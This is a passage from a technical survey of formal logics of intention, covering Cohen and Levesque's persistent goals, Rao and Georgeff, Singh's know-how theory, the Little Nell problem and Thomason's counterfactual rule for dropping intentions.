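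The belief and goal relations cannot take the place of an ordering. A non-actual course of events affects a formula's truth only if some agent considers it possible or aims for it, and then it helps determine only what that agent believes or wants. If the landlord believes that Ann may stay in her chair and that the room will then be cold, we can express his belief. But he does not know about the timer, so his belief does not settle what would have happened.

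A set of lines can represent forks indirectly, as courses that share their entire past with the actual one and differ from now on. Reading the models this way would bring them closer to Rao and Georgeff's trees, but the language has no operator for "some course with the same past". Even if we added one, we could use it to express only what could happen next, and we would still have to choose among the courses in which Ann sits still. A counterfactual would need both a further component in the models and a new operator in the language.

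This omission makes the theory simpler. To apply the theorem, we don't have to decide whether Ann's wish vanished a second ago or last winter. Whether a persistent goal comes true depends only on what actually happens and on what the agent believes and aims for along the way.

### Two definitions of intention

Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a persistent goal to have acted in a certain way. They need two definitions, because one can intend to do a particular thing, such as press a switch, or intend that something be the case, such as that the room be warm. The first definition, as Creel and colleagues give it, is:

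INTEND1(a) = P-GOAL( DONE( BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a ) )

An agent that intends an action a is committed to having done a immediately after believing it was about to do a. Without the belief requirement, a person could fulfil an intention to press a switch by accidentally leaning on it in the dark.

The second definition is longer. In it, e and e′ stand for sequences of events, and the same agent performs them:

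INTEND2(p) = P-GOAL( for some e, DONE( [ BEL(for some e′, HAPPENS(e′; p?)) and not GOAL(not HAPPENS(e; p?)) ]?; e; p? ) )

The agent is committed to having done something, e, after which p is true. Two conditions must hold just before the agent does e. First, the agent must believe that it is about to do something that will end with p being true. It need not know what, so Ann can intend that the room be warm before she has decided how to warm it. Second, the agent must not have the goal that e fail to happen next or fail to lead to p, which means that e happens next and ends with p in at least one of the courses of events that the agent aims for.

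Both definitions require more than the persistence theorem does. An agent who intends something is committed to acting with a belief about the act. If someone else switches on the heater, the room is warm, but Ann has not fulfilled her intention to warm it herself.

### The second clause and deviant causal chains

The condition about e is meant to rule out accidents like that of Chisholm's nephew, who is driving, upset by his plan to kill his uncle, when he runs him over. Suppose the nephew expects to drive to his uncle's house and shoot him. As he drives, he believes he is about to do something that will end with his uncle dead. A moment later, he does something that kills his uncle. If the definition contained only the first condition, the collision would fulfil his intention.

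Under the second condition, the nephew has not done what he was committed to doing, although he has killed his uncle. In every course of events he aims for, he reaches the house without hitting anyone, so the drive that ends in the collision does not happen next in any of them.

The formula compares what happened with the courses of events the agent was aiming for, much as Armstrong required the result to come about roughly as the agent had worked out. Like Armstrong's requirement, it therefore cannot rule out a deviation that occurs before the movement and leaves the rest of the plan intact. The man whose intention to shake as a signal makes him nervous, and so makes him shake, meets all the conditions if he was certain he was about to shake, although he did not shake on purpose. The shaking happens next in every course he was aiming for, it gives the signal, and he believed beforehand that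 he was about to do something with this result.

The result also depends on how finely the model divides events. If the collision and an ordinary drive are different types of event, the formula distinguishes them. If the model treats both as "drives", the same type of event, followed at some point by the uncle's death, may occur both in the nephew's plan and in the accident. Similarly, if a model of Bennett's gunman case contains only the shot and the victim's death right after it, the formula cannot distinguish death by the bullet from death by the wild pigs. A more detailed model could include the stampede, but its builder has to know that it matters how the shot led to the death.

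The second clause therefore gives the right answer about the nephew, provided the model is detailed enough, but it does so by requiring the events to match the plan. It does not require the intention to cause the act, and it contains none of the three counterfactuals.

### The dentist and the problem of side effects

Cohen and Levesque also wanted to explain how an agent can foresee a consequence without intending it. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain.

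GOAL alone is not enough to draw this distinction. Suppose the patient believes that whenever his tooth has been filled, he will have felt pain from the filling. In every course of events he aims for, the tooth is filled later, so he also feels the pain. Since he knows he hasn't felt it yet, the pain is one of his achievement goals. If Cohen and Levesque had defined intention in terms of achievement goals, their theory would imply that he intends the pain.

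Persistence is supposed to distinguish the filling from the pain. Suppose the patient hears in the waiting room of an injection that often prevents the pain. He now considers a painless filling possible and aims for one. He has stopped aiming for the pain without believing either that he has felt it or that he never will, so feeling it was not a persistent goal. He still has the persistent goal of getting the tooth filled. The two differ because he would stop aiming for the pain much more readily than for the filling.

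But "would" is not in the formula. The BEFORE clause concerns what the patient will actually come to believe, and this has odd results. Imagine three patients with exactly the same beliefs and goals as they enter the waiting room:

- The first hears that the injection often works, and begins to aim for a painless filling. He never had the persistent goal of feeling pain.
- The second hears nothing and has the tooth filled. As long as he aimed for the filling he also aimed for the pain, and he stopped only once he believed he had felt it. He therefore had the persistent goal of feeling pain.
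- The third hears that the injection always works, and concludes that he will never feel the pain. He stops aiming for it at that moment. But believing that something will never happen is one of the two permitted grounds for dropping a persistent goal, so he too had the persistent goal of feeling pain, and gave it up as hopeless.

There is no obvious reason for these patients to differ in their commitments before any of them has heard anything. The third case is especially awkward, since the formula does not distinguish relief at being spared the pain from giving up hope of it. A counterfactual would treat all three alike. If any of them had believed the filling would be painless, he would still have gone to the dentist, and he would not have looked for pain elsewhere.

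Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack made a related objection in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993). Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the patient avoids intending the side effect only if he at some point stops believing that it must accompany his end, so an agent who always believes in the link must intend both. The second patient illustrates this for goals. The same reasoning applies to intentions if the agent also expects to keep believing that the act that achieves one will achieve the other. Konolige and Pollack instead represent an agent's intentions as separate items linked as means and ends, so believing in a consequence does not automatically add another intention.

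A defender of the original theory could reply that hardly anyone is so certain of pain. If the patient thinks there is a slight chance of a painless filling, he can aim for a course of events in which the filling is painless, and the pain is then not even an achievement goal. This is a fair reply about pain, but many side effects are certain and leave the agent indifferent. For example, the patient is certain that his visit will take up some of the dentist's time, but he does not intend to take it up. Creel and colleagues accept that a trace of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their revision of it.

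### Ann's two histories and goals with reasons

In the request history, Ann presses only because the landlord asked, and she foresees the warmth of the room as a side effect. She is in the same position as the patient who hears nothing. She is certain throughout that her press will warm the room, so she aims for the warmth until she feels it.

She also satisfies the second definition of intention. Just before the press, she believes that she is about to do something that will end with the room being warm. In the courses she aims for, she presses the switch next and the room is warm afterwards. She knows she has not done this yet. Given that she knows her own beliefs and aims, she is committed to having warmed the room in this way until she believes she has done so. The same is true in the wish history. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, Ann therefore intends to warm the room in both histories,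 although in the request history she does not press the switch in order to warm it.

The theory has one more device that might seem to help. Persistent goals as defined so far are rather fanatical, because the agent cannot drop them even when the reason for having them disappears. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a condition q, which is usually the agent's reason:

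P-R-GOAL(p, q) = A-GOAL(p) and BEFORE( BEL(p) or BEL(never p) or BEL(not q), not GOAL(LATER p) )

The agent may now also drop the goal when it believes that q is false. We could take q to be the landlord's request and say that, in the request history, Ann's goal of pressing the switch is relative to that request. In the wish history, it would be relative to her wish for warmth.

However, the new clause only gives the agent another permitted ground for dropping the goal, so anyone who satisfies the original definition also satisfies this one, whatever q is. If Ann keeps her goal until she has pressed the switch, she has it relative to each of the landlord's request, her wish for warmth, and the price of tea. This is true in both histories, so the formula does not identify which reason she acts for.

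It can do so only if one of the reasons actually lapses. Suppose that on another evening the landlord telephones to withdraw his request, and Ann, who has already stood up, sits down again and no longer aims to press the switch. She still wants the room warm and believes the switch would warm it. Her goal of pressing the switch was therefore persistent relative to the request but not relative to her wish for a warm room. On the evening when she presses the switch, the landlord does not call, so whether she would have sat down if he had is a counterfactual question.

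## Requiring action without counterfactuals, 1991 to 2007

In his 1992 paper *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions*, Munindar Singh objected that the persistence theorem does not require the agent to act. In his example, which Creel's thesis quotes, Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh is always right about whether Kohl is there, and he never concludes that Kohl won't get there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the top, although neither man tries to bring this about and Kohl need not know of the goal.

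The same is true of a farmer who wants rain, just as it was of Ann and her snow. Three very different farmers can meet the theorem's conditions:

- The helpless farmer has no way of making rain.
- The procrastinator has rockets that would reliably bring rain from the clouds overhead, but he keeps putting off the launch.
- The farmer with duds launches a rocket every morning, and none of them works.

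The theorem implies that all three will get rain, but none of them produces it. According to Creel, Singh blamed two omissions. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, but this does not rule out postponing action forever. They also do not assume fairness, the condition that an agent who tries often enough eventually succeeds.

In *Combining Intentions and Know-How* (1994), a chapter of his later book on the subject, Singh adds that the argument reverses cause and effect, and that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." If the farmer gives up his goal only when he learns that it has rained, we can infer from his giving up that it rained, but a change in his mind can't make it rain.

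Singh's 1992 paper raises two further objections. Under the definition, an agent cannot intend to repeat an act it has just done, because a persistent goal must be something the agent currently believes to be false. Nor can a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee properly fulfil either intention if he picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because he must believe beforehand that he is about to do the whole sequence.

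Several logics from this period require the agent to act but don't use counterfactuals. The earliest appeared a year before Singh's paper.

### Intentions that lead to acts

Rao and Georgeff represent intentions by a further set of trees, beside those for belief and goal. The formula does(e) is true when e comes next on every branch from the present moment, successfully or not. Their axiom linking intention to action is:

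INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Under this axiom, an agent who intends to do e now does e, or at least tries. The axiom applies only to single basic actions, and it allows agents to do things they don't intend. If the procrastinator intends to launch a rocket *now*, he launches it, but the axiom implies nothing about rain.

Because does(e) concerns every branch, the axiom also removes branches from the tree. Once Ann intends to press the switch, every branch from that moment begins with a press, successful or failed, and none begins with her sitting still. To compare her press with an alternative, we have to go back to a branching point before she formed the intention. Rao and Georgeff accept something similar when they say that an agent with a choice of actions can't act intentionally until she has deliberated and picked one. They suggest treating deliberation itself as an action.

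They then describe three kinds of agent by how long each keeps the intention that p inevitably come true:

- A blindly committed agent keeps it until she believes p.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until she believes p or no longer believes that p is an option.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until she believes p or no longer has p as a goal.

Each of these rules would allow an agent to keep an intention forever, so a further axiom requires her to drop it eventually on every branch. A blindly committed agent may drop it only when she believes p, so she comes to believe p on every branch. The single-minded agent does too if she goes on believing until then that p is an option, and so does the open-minded agent if she keeps p as a goal until then. If the agent is also competent, p comes true on every branch.

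For our farmers this is even worse than Cohen and Levesque's theorem. If the helpless farmer is blindly committed to rain and is competent, it rains in every possible future, not just the actual one. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that these theorems never use the axiom linking intention to action, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They add that an agent cannot ensure that she will go on seeing her goal as an option.

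They therefore prove another theorem about single-minded agents. It assumes that at every moment the agent intends some basic action, which by the axiom she performs, and that she does not lose her beliefs about p as she acts. She then comes to believe p, and if she is competent, p comes true. But the formula doesn't require her actions to have anything to do with p. The helpless farmer can plough on Monday and mend a fence on Tuesday, intending each job as he does it, and the theorem still implies that it will rain. The proof uses his actions and preserved beliefs only to show that he still regards rain as an option. The rest of the proof depends on the rule that he must drop his intention sooner or later.

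Rao and Georgeff make more progress with Ann's request history, in which she presses only because the landlord asked. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, her certainty that the room will warm makes warmth one of her goals. Rao and Georgeff instead require that, for each world the agent believes possible, at least one of her goal worlds be that world with some branches removed. She may also have goal worlds that match nothing she believes possible, including one where she presses and the room stays cold. Ann can therefore stay certain of the warmth indefinitely without having it as a goal or intending it. The same is true of the dental patient and his pain.

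Their models can therefore give Ann an intention to warm the room in the wish history and no such intention in the request history, but only because whoever builds the model writes the difference in. This also does not help if Ann intends both to warm the room and to do as the landlord asked, but gets up because of only one of these intentions. Whichever it is, she has the same intentions, intends to press, and presses. This is Davidson's case of the man who exercises for one of his two reasons, with intentions in place of wants.

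The axiom also holds when Ann presses the switch out of habit. It is a material conditional, so it is true whenever she presses, even if her hand would have gone to the switch without any intention. The timer makes no difference, since the axiom places no condition on what the press achieves.

### Knowing how to bring a goal about

Singh's own remedy is to require that agents know how to do what they intend and that they act on the intention. A man who intends to swim across a river can't count on succeeding if the only way he knows of crossing is by the bridge, and he won't succeed if he walks away from the bank.

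The formal theory in *Combining Intentions and Know-How* also uses a branching future. Singh calls each branch a scenario, and the model specifies which scenario actually happens. In *Intentions*, an earlier chapter of the book, he bases intention on strategies. A strategy is an instruction such as "bring about q", or several instructions joined by "then", "if" and "while". An agent intends whatever comes about in every scenario where it successfully carries out its strategy.

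An agent knows how to bring about q if q is already true, or if it knows of an available action after which, whatever the outcome, q will be true or the agent will again know how to bring q about. The steps must end after finitely many actions. They form a tree that specifies what to do after each possible outcome of each action. A strategy selects an action if the action is the first step of such a tree.

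Singh adds two conditions on how agents behave:

1. If an agent's strategy selects at least one action, the agent in fact performs one of the selected actions.
2. An agent does not revise its strategy as long as it is able to proceed with it.

The first condition applies even when several actions would do equally well. Singh mentions Buridan's donkey, which starves because it can't choose between two equally tempting bales of hay. Under his condition, the donkey has to step towards one of them.

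His success theorem is then:

If an agent has a strategy and knows how to carry it out, and p comes about whenever the agent carries it out, then p will in fact come about.

The proof goes through the tree one action at a time. Since the agent has know-how, its strategy selects some action, and by the first condition the agent performs a selected action. The tree contains a next action for whatever happens after that. By the second condition the agent still has the rest of its strategy, so it performs that action too. The tree is finite, so the agent finishes, and p comes about.

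This deals correctly with all three farmers. Neither the helpless farmer nor the farmer with duds has a tree of actions that ends in rain, however hard the second one tries. The procrastinator has one, but he violates the first condition if bringing about rain is his strategy. Singh also derives success from know-how, whereas Cohen and Levesque, and Rao and Georgeff, derive it from the assumption that agents eventually drop their goals or intentions. If agents drop an intention once they have succeeded, it follows from Singh's account that a capable agent eventually drops it.

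Singh deliberately keeps the second condition modest, asking agents to persist only while things are going well. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), he had already criticised Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment and asked for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of limited agents. In *Intentions*, he doubts that any purely qualitative rule can settle how long an agent should persist, because this depends on costs and benefits, including the cost of thinking about it.

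In the same chapter, Singh considers a stronger rule, under which an agent that adopts an intention can perform only actions that could serve it. He rejects this rule because the agent would immediately lose the ability to do anything incompatible with its intention. His own condition restricts only the real scenario. So his models, unlike Rao and Georgeff's, retain until the press the branch on which Ann sits still, and we can check whether the room warms on that branch.

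The success theorem, however, does not take into account what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the helpless farmer knows that the monsoon will arrive within a month, whatever he does. Every action open to him, including ploughing, is then the first step of a tree that ends in rain. On Singh's definition he therefore knows how to bring about rain, and if he ploughs and the rain comes, the theorem's prediction is correct. Similarly, if Ann knew about the timer, sitting still would count as a way of warming the room. Singh's definition lacks von Wright's contrast, that the result would not otherwise have come about. Logics of "seeing to it that" add a condition of this kind.

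In the actual timer history Ann doesn't know about the timer, so her strategy selects the press and the theorem correctly predicts warmth. In the request history her strategy is presumably to get the switch pressed. If the room warms on every scenario on which she does this, the definition implies that she intends the warmth, but if we add one scenario on which the heater breaks down, she no longer intends it. Under this definition, whether she intends to warm the room depends on the heater's reliability, which has nothing to do with why she got up.

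Singh notes that many philosophers take intentions to cause actions. He mentions a person whose arm moves as he had intended, but only because a neurosurgeon has sent a pulse through an electrode. Singh thinks such puzzles are of limited value in computer science, at least for now, and treats the causation of action as a matter of the agent's architecture, particularly its procedures for selecting actions. This is a reasonable reply if we can read the program, since we can then trace which stored strategy led to the act. But we learn this from the program rather than from the formula, which would also be true of another program that did the same thing for a different reason.

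The theorem also requires an agent to know a great deal. Singh notes that he knows how to drive to work, but will get there only if his car doesn't break down and the bridge on his route doesn't collapse. Strictly speaking, then, he has no plan that succeeds in every scenario. He proposes to consider only models of normal conditions, but leaves open how to decide what is normal. Deciding this would require listing everything that might prevent an action and everything the action might change, both long-standing problems in artificial intelligence.

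### Ability and rational plans

An agent that knows several ways of reaching a goal also has to choose one. Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance consider this choice in *ECASL: A Model of Rational Agency for Communicating Agents* (2005). They work in the situation calculus, a formal language in which a situation is the result of a sequence of actions and axioms state what each action changes. They want to connect the intention that something be the case with the intention to do something about it.

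Roughly, an agent is able to achieve a goal if it has a plan that it knows it can carry out and knows will achieve the goal. A plan is rational if, as far as the agent can tell, it serves the agent's goals at least as well as any alternative. The theorem is that an agent that is able to achieve what it intends, and acts rationally, eventually achieves it if nobody interferes.

The last condition, freedom from interference, is a separate assumption in Khan and Lespérance's theorem. Singh instead includes what other agents might do in his scenarios, so his agent's know-how has to cope with every possible disturbance. If a visitor turns the heater off each time Ann turns it on, Khan and Lespérance's theorem does not apply, even if she is able to warm the room when undisturbed.

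The helpless farmer and the farmer with duds are not able to bring rain, and the procrastinator isn't acting rationally if he really intends it. Ann is both able and rational in the wish history, and nothing interferes. The hidden timer doesn't change this, because rationality depends on what she knows.

In the request history, pressing is a rational way of doing what the landlord asked. Suppose again that she intends both to please him and to be warm. Pressing serves both intentions and would remain rational if she gave up either. Rationality concerns how well a plan fits an agent's goals, so we cannot use it to determine which goal led her to press.

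Ann presses the switch out of habit and would have pressed it in any case. Because she believes tonight that it works, her press agrees with a rational plan. On an evening when she believed the switch was dead and wanted only warmth, the same movement would not be part of a rational plan. The theorem's assumptions hold of her tonight but would fail on that other evening.

### Ruling out endless postponement

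Creel and colleagues return to Cohen and Levesque's linear time and keep the definition of a persistent goal unchanged. They replace the definitions of intention, however, and distinguish two kinds. An agent with a future-directed intention is committed to having brought something about, but may not know how. An agent with a present-directed intention also believes that a particular sequence of its own acts is about to do it:

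FUTURE-INTEND(p) = P-GOAL( for some a, DONE(a; p?) )

PRESENT-INTEND(p) = for some e, FUTURE-INTEND(p) and BEL(HAPPENS(e; p?))

The cafeteria worker can now have future-directed intentions to serve both drinks, and form a present-directed one when he decides which to pour.

To rule out procrastination they add a new assumption, which they call "no infinite deferral":

If P-GOAL(p) and not BEFORE( BEL(never p), not GOAL(LATER p) ), then eventually PRESENT-INTEND(p)

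In words, if an agent drops a persistent goal without first concluding that the goal is hopeless, then at some time the agent believes that certain acts of its own are about to bring the goal about. If it is right, it performs those acts and the goal comes true. So the agent has to perform at least one act.

The rule excludes the helpless farmer, but it excludes too much. Many farmers want rain, never imagine that they could produce it, and stop wanting it when they see it fall. Under the rule this can't happen if the want was a persistent goal. The version in Creel's thesis, written two years earlier, avoids this problem because it applies only to an agent who already has the future-directed intention, and a farmer who merely hopes for rain has no such intention.

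The thesis proposes to get rid of the old theorem by dropping the assumption that nobody keeps a goal forever, but the theorem can still be proved without that assumption when the premise about despair is written with BEFORE. The new rule does add that the agent intends to act, but only "eventually". The formula would be satisfied even if it rained in May and the farmer formed his intention in June.

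Even if the act comes first, it need not help cause the outcome. The farmer who expects the monsoon believes that a month of ploughing will end in rain. If he is committed to having done something that ends in rain, he has a present-directed intention to bring rain about, and he fulfils it by ploughing.

The revision also changes what it is to intend an act, so that an agent intends to do a only if, for some outcome s, it has the persistent goal of having done a with outcome s. Creel and colleagues use this condition to handle repeated acts. A lumberjack who has just chopped can intend to chop again because he wants a deeper cut this time. Someone who rings an alarm twice intends the second ring to warn the people now within earshot.

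As printed, though, the definition doesn't quite do this. An outcome is a set of complete courses of events, and whether a course belongs to it does not depend on the moment. Suppose the lumberjack knows that he has just chopped and believes that the chop did not achieve outcome s. Then no course he considers possible belongs to s. By realism, no course he aims for does either, so he can't aim to achieve s with his next chop. Defining an outcome as a set of pairs, each consisting of a course and a moment, would fix this, because "the cut is this deep" could then be false after one chop and true after the next.

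With or without that repair, the definition requires only that there be *some* outcome. Shortly before she presses in the request history, Ann foresees that the landlord will be satisfied and that the room will warm, and she is committed to her press having both results, so either can serve as s. The same is true in the other three histories, including the habit history, where her expectations make no difference to what her hand does. The definition therefore ensures that Ann intends the press together with an outcome, but not that she presses for the sake of that outcome.

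Creel and colleagues similarly concede that Chisholm's nephew fulfils his future-directed intention to kill his uncle when he runs him over by accident. They reply that the nephew had no present-directed intention to kill him, since he did not expect the collision. This reply does not cover the man who shakes from nerves, since the man did expect to shake.

### What can be proved and checked

None of these theories needs to specify which possible worlds are closest to the actual one, so they can build on logics whose properties are already known. Rao and Georgeff extend CTL*, a branching-time logic for reasoning about programs, and give belief, goal and intention the usual possible-worlds treatment, but they do not attempt a complete set of axioms. Singh's *Intentions* gives axioms for its operator for carrying out a strategy and proves them sound and complete. The proof takes the truths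 of the underlying logic as given, partly because nobody had yet found axioms for CTL*.

The success theorems are also useful when an agent fails. If Ann intends to warm the room and the room stays cold, Singh's theorem implies that she didn't know how to carry out her strategy, didn't perform an action it selected, or changed her strategy while it was still working. A designer can check each of these. Cohen and Levesque's theorem is less helpful, because a designer who used it to diagnose a failed rainmaking program would check the program's beliefs about rain rather than its rockets.

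Violations of some requirements can be found in a finite log of a single run that records the program's beliefs, intentions and acts at every step. If the program intends a basic action at one step and does something else next, it has violated Rao and Georgeff's axiom. If it drops an intention that it still believes unachieved and possible, it is not single-minded. No finite log can show that a program will postpone something forever, since it might act at the next step, so a test for procrastination needs a deadline. Know-how is even harder to check because it depends on branches that the program didn't take, so the test needs a model of the surroundings as well as a log.

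Such checks suit programs that store their beliefs and intentions explicitly. Creel's thesis mentions one, the Procedural Reasoning System, whose first application was detecting faults on the Space Shuttle. Creel also built a small agent in Jess, a tool for writing rule-based programs. His program represents only one agent and one course of events.

A designer can also impose a requirement on every run, as with persistent goals. For example, a rule might allow a program to press the switch only if it believes that pressing will bring about something it intends. A program with Ann's habit complies tonight, but it breaks the rule in any run where it believes the switch is dead and presses it anyway, so a tester can expose the habit by arranging such a run. Such a requirement is about as close as a weak claim comes to the means counterfactual. It covers what the program does whenever it lacks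 the belief, but not what would have happened tonight.

The rule still lets a program with several goals press for any of them. If the program intends both to warm the room and to please the landlord, any press that serves both goals satisfies the rule, whichever intention prompted it. Requiring the program to intend warmth whenever it presses would not solve this, because a press that served both goals would still comply. The requirement would also forbid the program to press at the landlord's request when it did not want warmth.

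## Agents that reason about their own future actions, 1982 to 2018

So far, this report has discussed counterfactuals used to explain what an agent did. An agent also needs them to review its own plans, because an intention is pointless if the goal would come about without it. Drew McDermott encountered this issue in 1982 in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, a paper on how a planning program can represent time.

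### Dudley's plan

In McDermott's story, Nell is tied to a railway track and a train is coming. Dudley has time to save her. He follows the rule that if Nell is going to be killed, he must remove her from the track, so he plans to go to her and untie her. He expects the plan to work, so he now expects Nell to live. But he also has a routine that deletes plans once they lose their justification, and his justification for this one was the belief that Nell was going to be killed. He therefore deletes the plan, which leads him to believe again that she is going to be killed, so he makes the plan again, and the cycle repeats.

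Some programs might loop forever, while others might wrongly conclude that Nell is safe without any action by Dudley. McDermott attributed the problem to the logic he had been using, a version of the situation calculus in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. He held that no implementation of this logic could handle the case correctly.

Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, presents the case to philosophers, who as far as he knew had never discussed it. In his version Dudley drops the intention and Nell dies. The argument, in a form close to Thomason's, has four premises:

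1. Dudley intends to rescue Nell.
2. An agent that intends to bring about a goal believes that the goal will come about.
3. An agent that believes a goal will come about does not need an intention to bring it about.
4. An agent drops an intention that it does not need.

It follows that Dudley drops his intention as soon as he has formed it.

Thomason defends premise 2 by pointing out that we use our intentions in further planning. If he intends to spend August in London, he can plan to see a play at the Globe that month, and he has to rule out the opera in San Francisco. Both steps rely on the belief that he will be in London. Even if people often intend things they are not sure of achieving, as one could object, this would not solve the problem for Dudley, who is sure. It would also be strange if an agent could keep only the intentions it had doubts about.

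Good examples also support Premise 4. If Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and a friend then tells him that she will bring some, it is reasonable for him to drop his intention. In 1945 the Allies likewise dropped their intention to invade the Japanese home islands when Japan offered to surrender.

### Two early replies

Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that planners should reason about possible events as well as actual ones. As Thomason reports the proposal, Dudley acts because Nell *might* be killed, meaning that she is killed in at least one possible future. He can still believe this after he has made his plan and expects her to live. Haas thus rejects premise 3, because an agent can need an intention even when it believes that the goal will come about.

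Thomason objects that this makes intentions too hard to drop. There is always a remote possibility that Alex's friend will forget the beer, yet Alex is right to rely on her. It also gives agents too many reasons to act. A share price might rise, which is a reason to buy, and might fall, which is a reason to sell. If a villain is about to toss a coin to decide whether to tie Nell to the track or throw her in the river, Dudley would have to adopt contradictory goals. Haas could reply that these reasons are only provisional and that the agent still has to weigh them against each other, but then the weighing provides most of the explanation of Dudley's intention.

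Cohen and Levesque reject premise 4. In their account, Dudley has a persistent goal, so being confident that his plan will work does not let him drop the goal. Thomason accepts that this solves the problem as long as Nell needs rescuing only once and Dudley knows this. But if Alex has a persistent goal of having beer, he still goes to the shop after his friend has promised to bring some, because he does not have it yet. Thomason thinks such stubbornness may suit robots that take their goals from other people's commands, but not agents that form their own goals.

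He counts only two grounds for dropping a goal in Cohen and Levesque's theory, which overlooks persistent goals relative to a condition. If Alex's goal is relative to the condition that nobody else will bring beer, he may drop it when his friend promises to bring some. If Dudley's goal is relative to the condition that nobody else will save Nell, he has to keep it, because his confidence that she will be saved rests on his own plan. This works without a counterfactual, but whoever sets the condition has to foresee every other way the goal might come about, such as beer from a neighbour, a delivery or a raffle. The condition that there would be no beer if Alex did nothing about it covers all of these, but Cohen and Levesque's language cannot express it.

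### Conditionals about one's own acts

Thomason quotes McDermott as wanting to express "Nell is going to be mashed unless I save her" and adding that "unless" is a nontrivial concept. The simplest reading of "p unless q" is the material conditional "if not q, then p", but this reading is useless when q is an act the agent intends.

Once Dudley is sure that he will untie Nell, he unties her in every world compatible with his beliefs. In each of these worlds "if I do not untie Nell, she dies" is therefore trivially true, and so is "if I do not untie Nell, she lives". In general:

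If BEL(I act), then BEL(if I do not act, then p), for every p

Dudley believes all these conditionals whatever he knows about the train, so a rule for reviewing intentions that relies on one of them will give bad results. If the rule is that he drops the intention when he believes "if I do not untie her, she lives", he drops it at once, and the original problem returns. If the rule is instead that he keeps the intention as long as he believes "she dies unless I untie her", he keeps it for as long as he expects to untie her, even after hearing that the railway has cancelled the train.

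Before he decided, he stayed at home in some of his belief worlds, so the conditionals were not trivial, but they could still mislead him. Suppose he knows that he would stay at home only if he heard that someone had already freed Nell. In every belief world where he stays at home, she is safe, so he believes "if I stay at home, Nell will be safe". If he acted on this belief, he would stay at home and she would die.

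Deliberation therefore needs a conditional that can be evaluated at worlds the agent does not believe possible. Stalnaker's and Lewis's counterfactuals allow this, since the closest worlds in which Dudley stays at home need not be worlds he believes possible. If the ranking of worlds by closeness holds the train and the ropes fixed, Nell dies in those worlds, however sure Dudley is that he will go.

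Decision theorists call this difficulty the five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2018). A program has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. It has access to its own code, searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars", and takes the note for which it has proved the higher payoff. Suppose it first finds a proof that it gets five dollars if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. It then takes the five, so the absurd conditional about the ten is true because its "if" part is false. Such a proof can exist because of Löb's theorem, which says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The program can prove that if the pair of conditionals is provable, and its search finds that proof first, it will take the five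 and so make the pair true. Dudley's trivial conditionals follow from a decision he has already made, whereas the program makes its decision because of a trivial conditional.

### Thomason's rule for dropping intentions

Thomason returns to McDermott's suggestion and replaces premise 3 with a counterfactual. In the most natural version, an agent should drop an intention if it believes the goal would come about even if it did nothing. But it is unclear what counts as doing nothing. If Dudley's only options are to rescue Nell or cook breakfast, he has to ask what would happen if he cooked breakfast, which is also an action.

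One could instead ask what would happen if the agent did not carry out its present plan. This fails if there are two equally good routes to the track. If Dudley did not take his chosen route, he would take the other one, and Nell would still live, but this is no reason to give up the plan. Ann's gas stove raised the same difficulty for the outcome counterfactual. Thomason therefore settles on a rule that covers every plan for the goal:

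An agent should drop an intention to bring about G if it believes that G would come about even if the agent did not act on any plan to achieve G.

Dudley keeps his intention because Nell would die if he had no plan to rescue her. Alex drops his because his friend would bring the beer anyway. Ann would not need to press the switch for warmth if she knew about the timer, but it is hidden, so she keeps her intention. This is the right result for a rule about what she believes. Anscombe's remark fits well with Thomason's rule, under which telling a man that Q will happen whether or not he does P gives him grounds to drop his intention to bring about Q by doing P.

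The rule depends on how we distinguish plans. Suppose Ann intends both to warm the room and to please the landlord, who wants the switch tested. Now suppose she did not act on any plan to warm the room. If pressing the switch for the landlord counts as a different plan, she would still press it, the room would warm, and her intention to warm it is not needed. If any plan that includes pressing the switch counts as a plan to warm the room, she would not press it, and the intention is needed. We must therefore decide whether a plan includes its purpose before we can apply the rule.

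Thomason raises his own puzzle, in which Dudley and his colleague Dick have each promised to rescue Nell if the other does not. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes. If each also works out that the other will reason this way, both go, and each further step of reasoning changes the answer again. Thomason does not count this against the rule, since common sense has no answer either. That seems a fair defence of the analysis, but someone building two rescue robots would have to add a way to break the tie.

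Thomason thinks it was a mistake to doubt that a program could use such a rule. In earlier work with Jeremy Lent, he had shown how to use a logic of time and action to interpret conditionals about acts that the agent may never perform. He adds that a planning agent usually already has other intentions. Before the news about Nell, Dudley meant to make breakfast, eat it, wash the dishes and read a novel. To find out whether the rescue is needless, he only has to work out what would happen to Nell if he spent the morning that way, which should be no harder than ordinary planning.

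A program could also store its reasons for each belief about the future, then check whether its belief that the goal will come about depends on its beliefs about its own intended acts. Dudley's belief that Nell will live depends on such beliefs, whereas Alex's belief that there will be beer depends on his beliefs about his friend.

### Intentions in a database

Yoav Shoham made a similar separation the basis of a whole approach in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, describe the arrangement. A planner, whose inner workings the theory leaves open, sends entries to a database of beliefs and a database of intentions. A belief is a statement with a date, and an intention is a pair (a, t), which means that the agent will do a at time t. The databases must remain consistent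 with each other, and Shoham sets three conditions:

- If one intended act immediately follows another, the results of the earlier act must not rule out the preconditions of the later one.
- An agent that intends an act does not believe that its preconditions are false.
- An agent that intends an act believes that its results will come about.

The last condition is close to premise 2. The conditions require the agent to believe in the results, but only to avoid *disbelieving* the preconditions. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a household robot called Bobby. Bobby can intend to buy food, and go on to plan what to cook, without yet believing that it has enough money.

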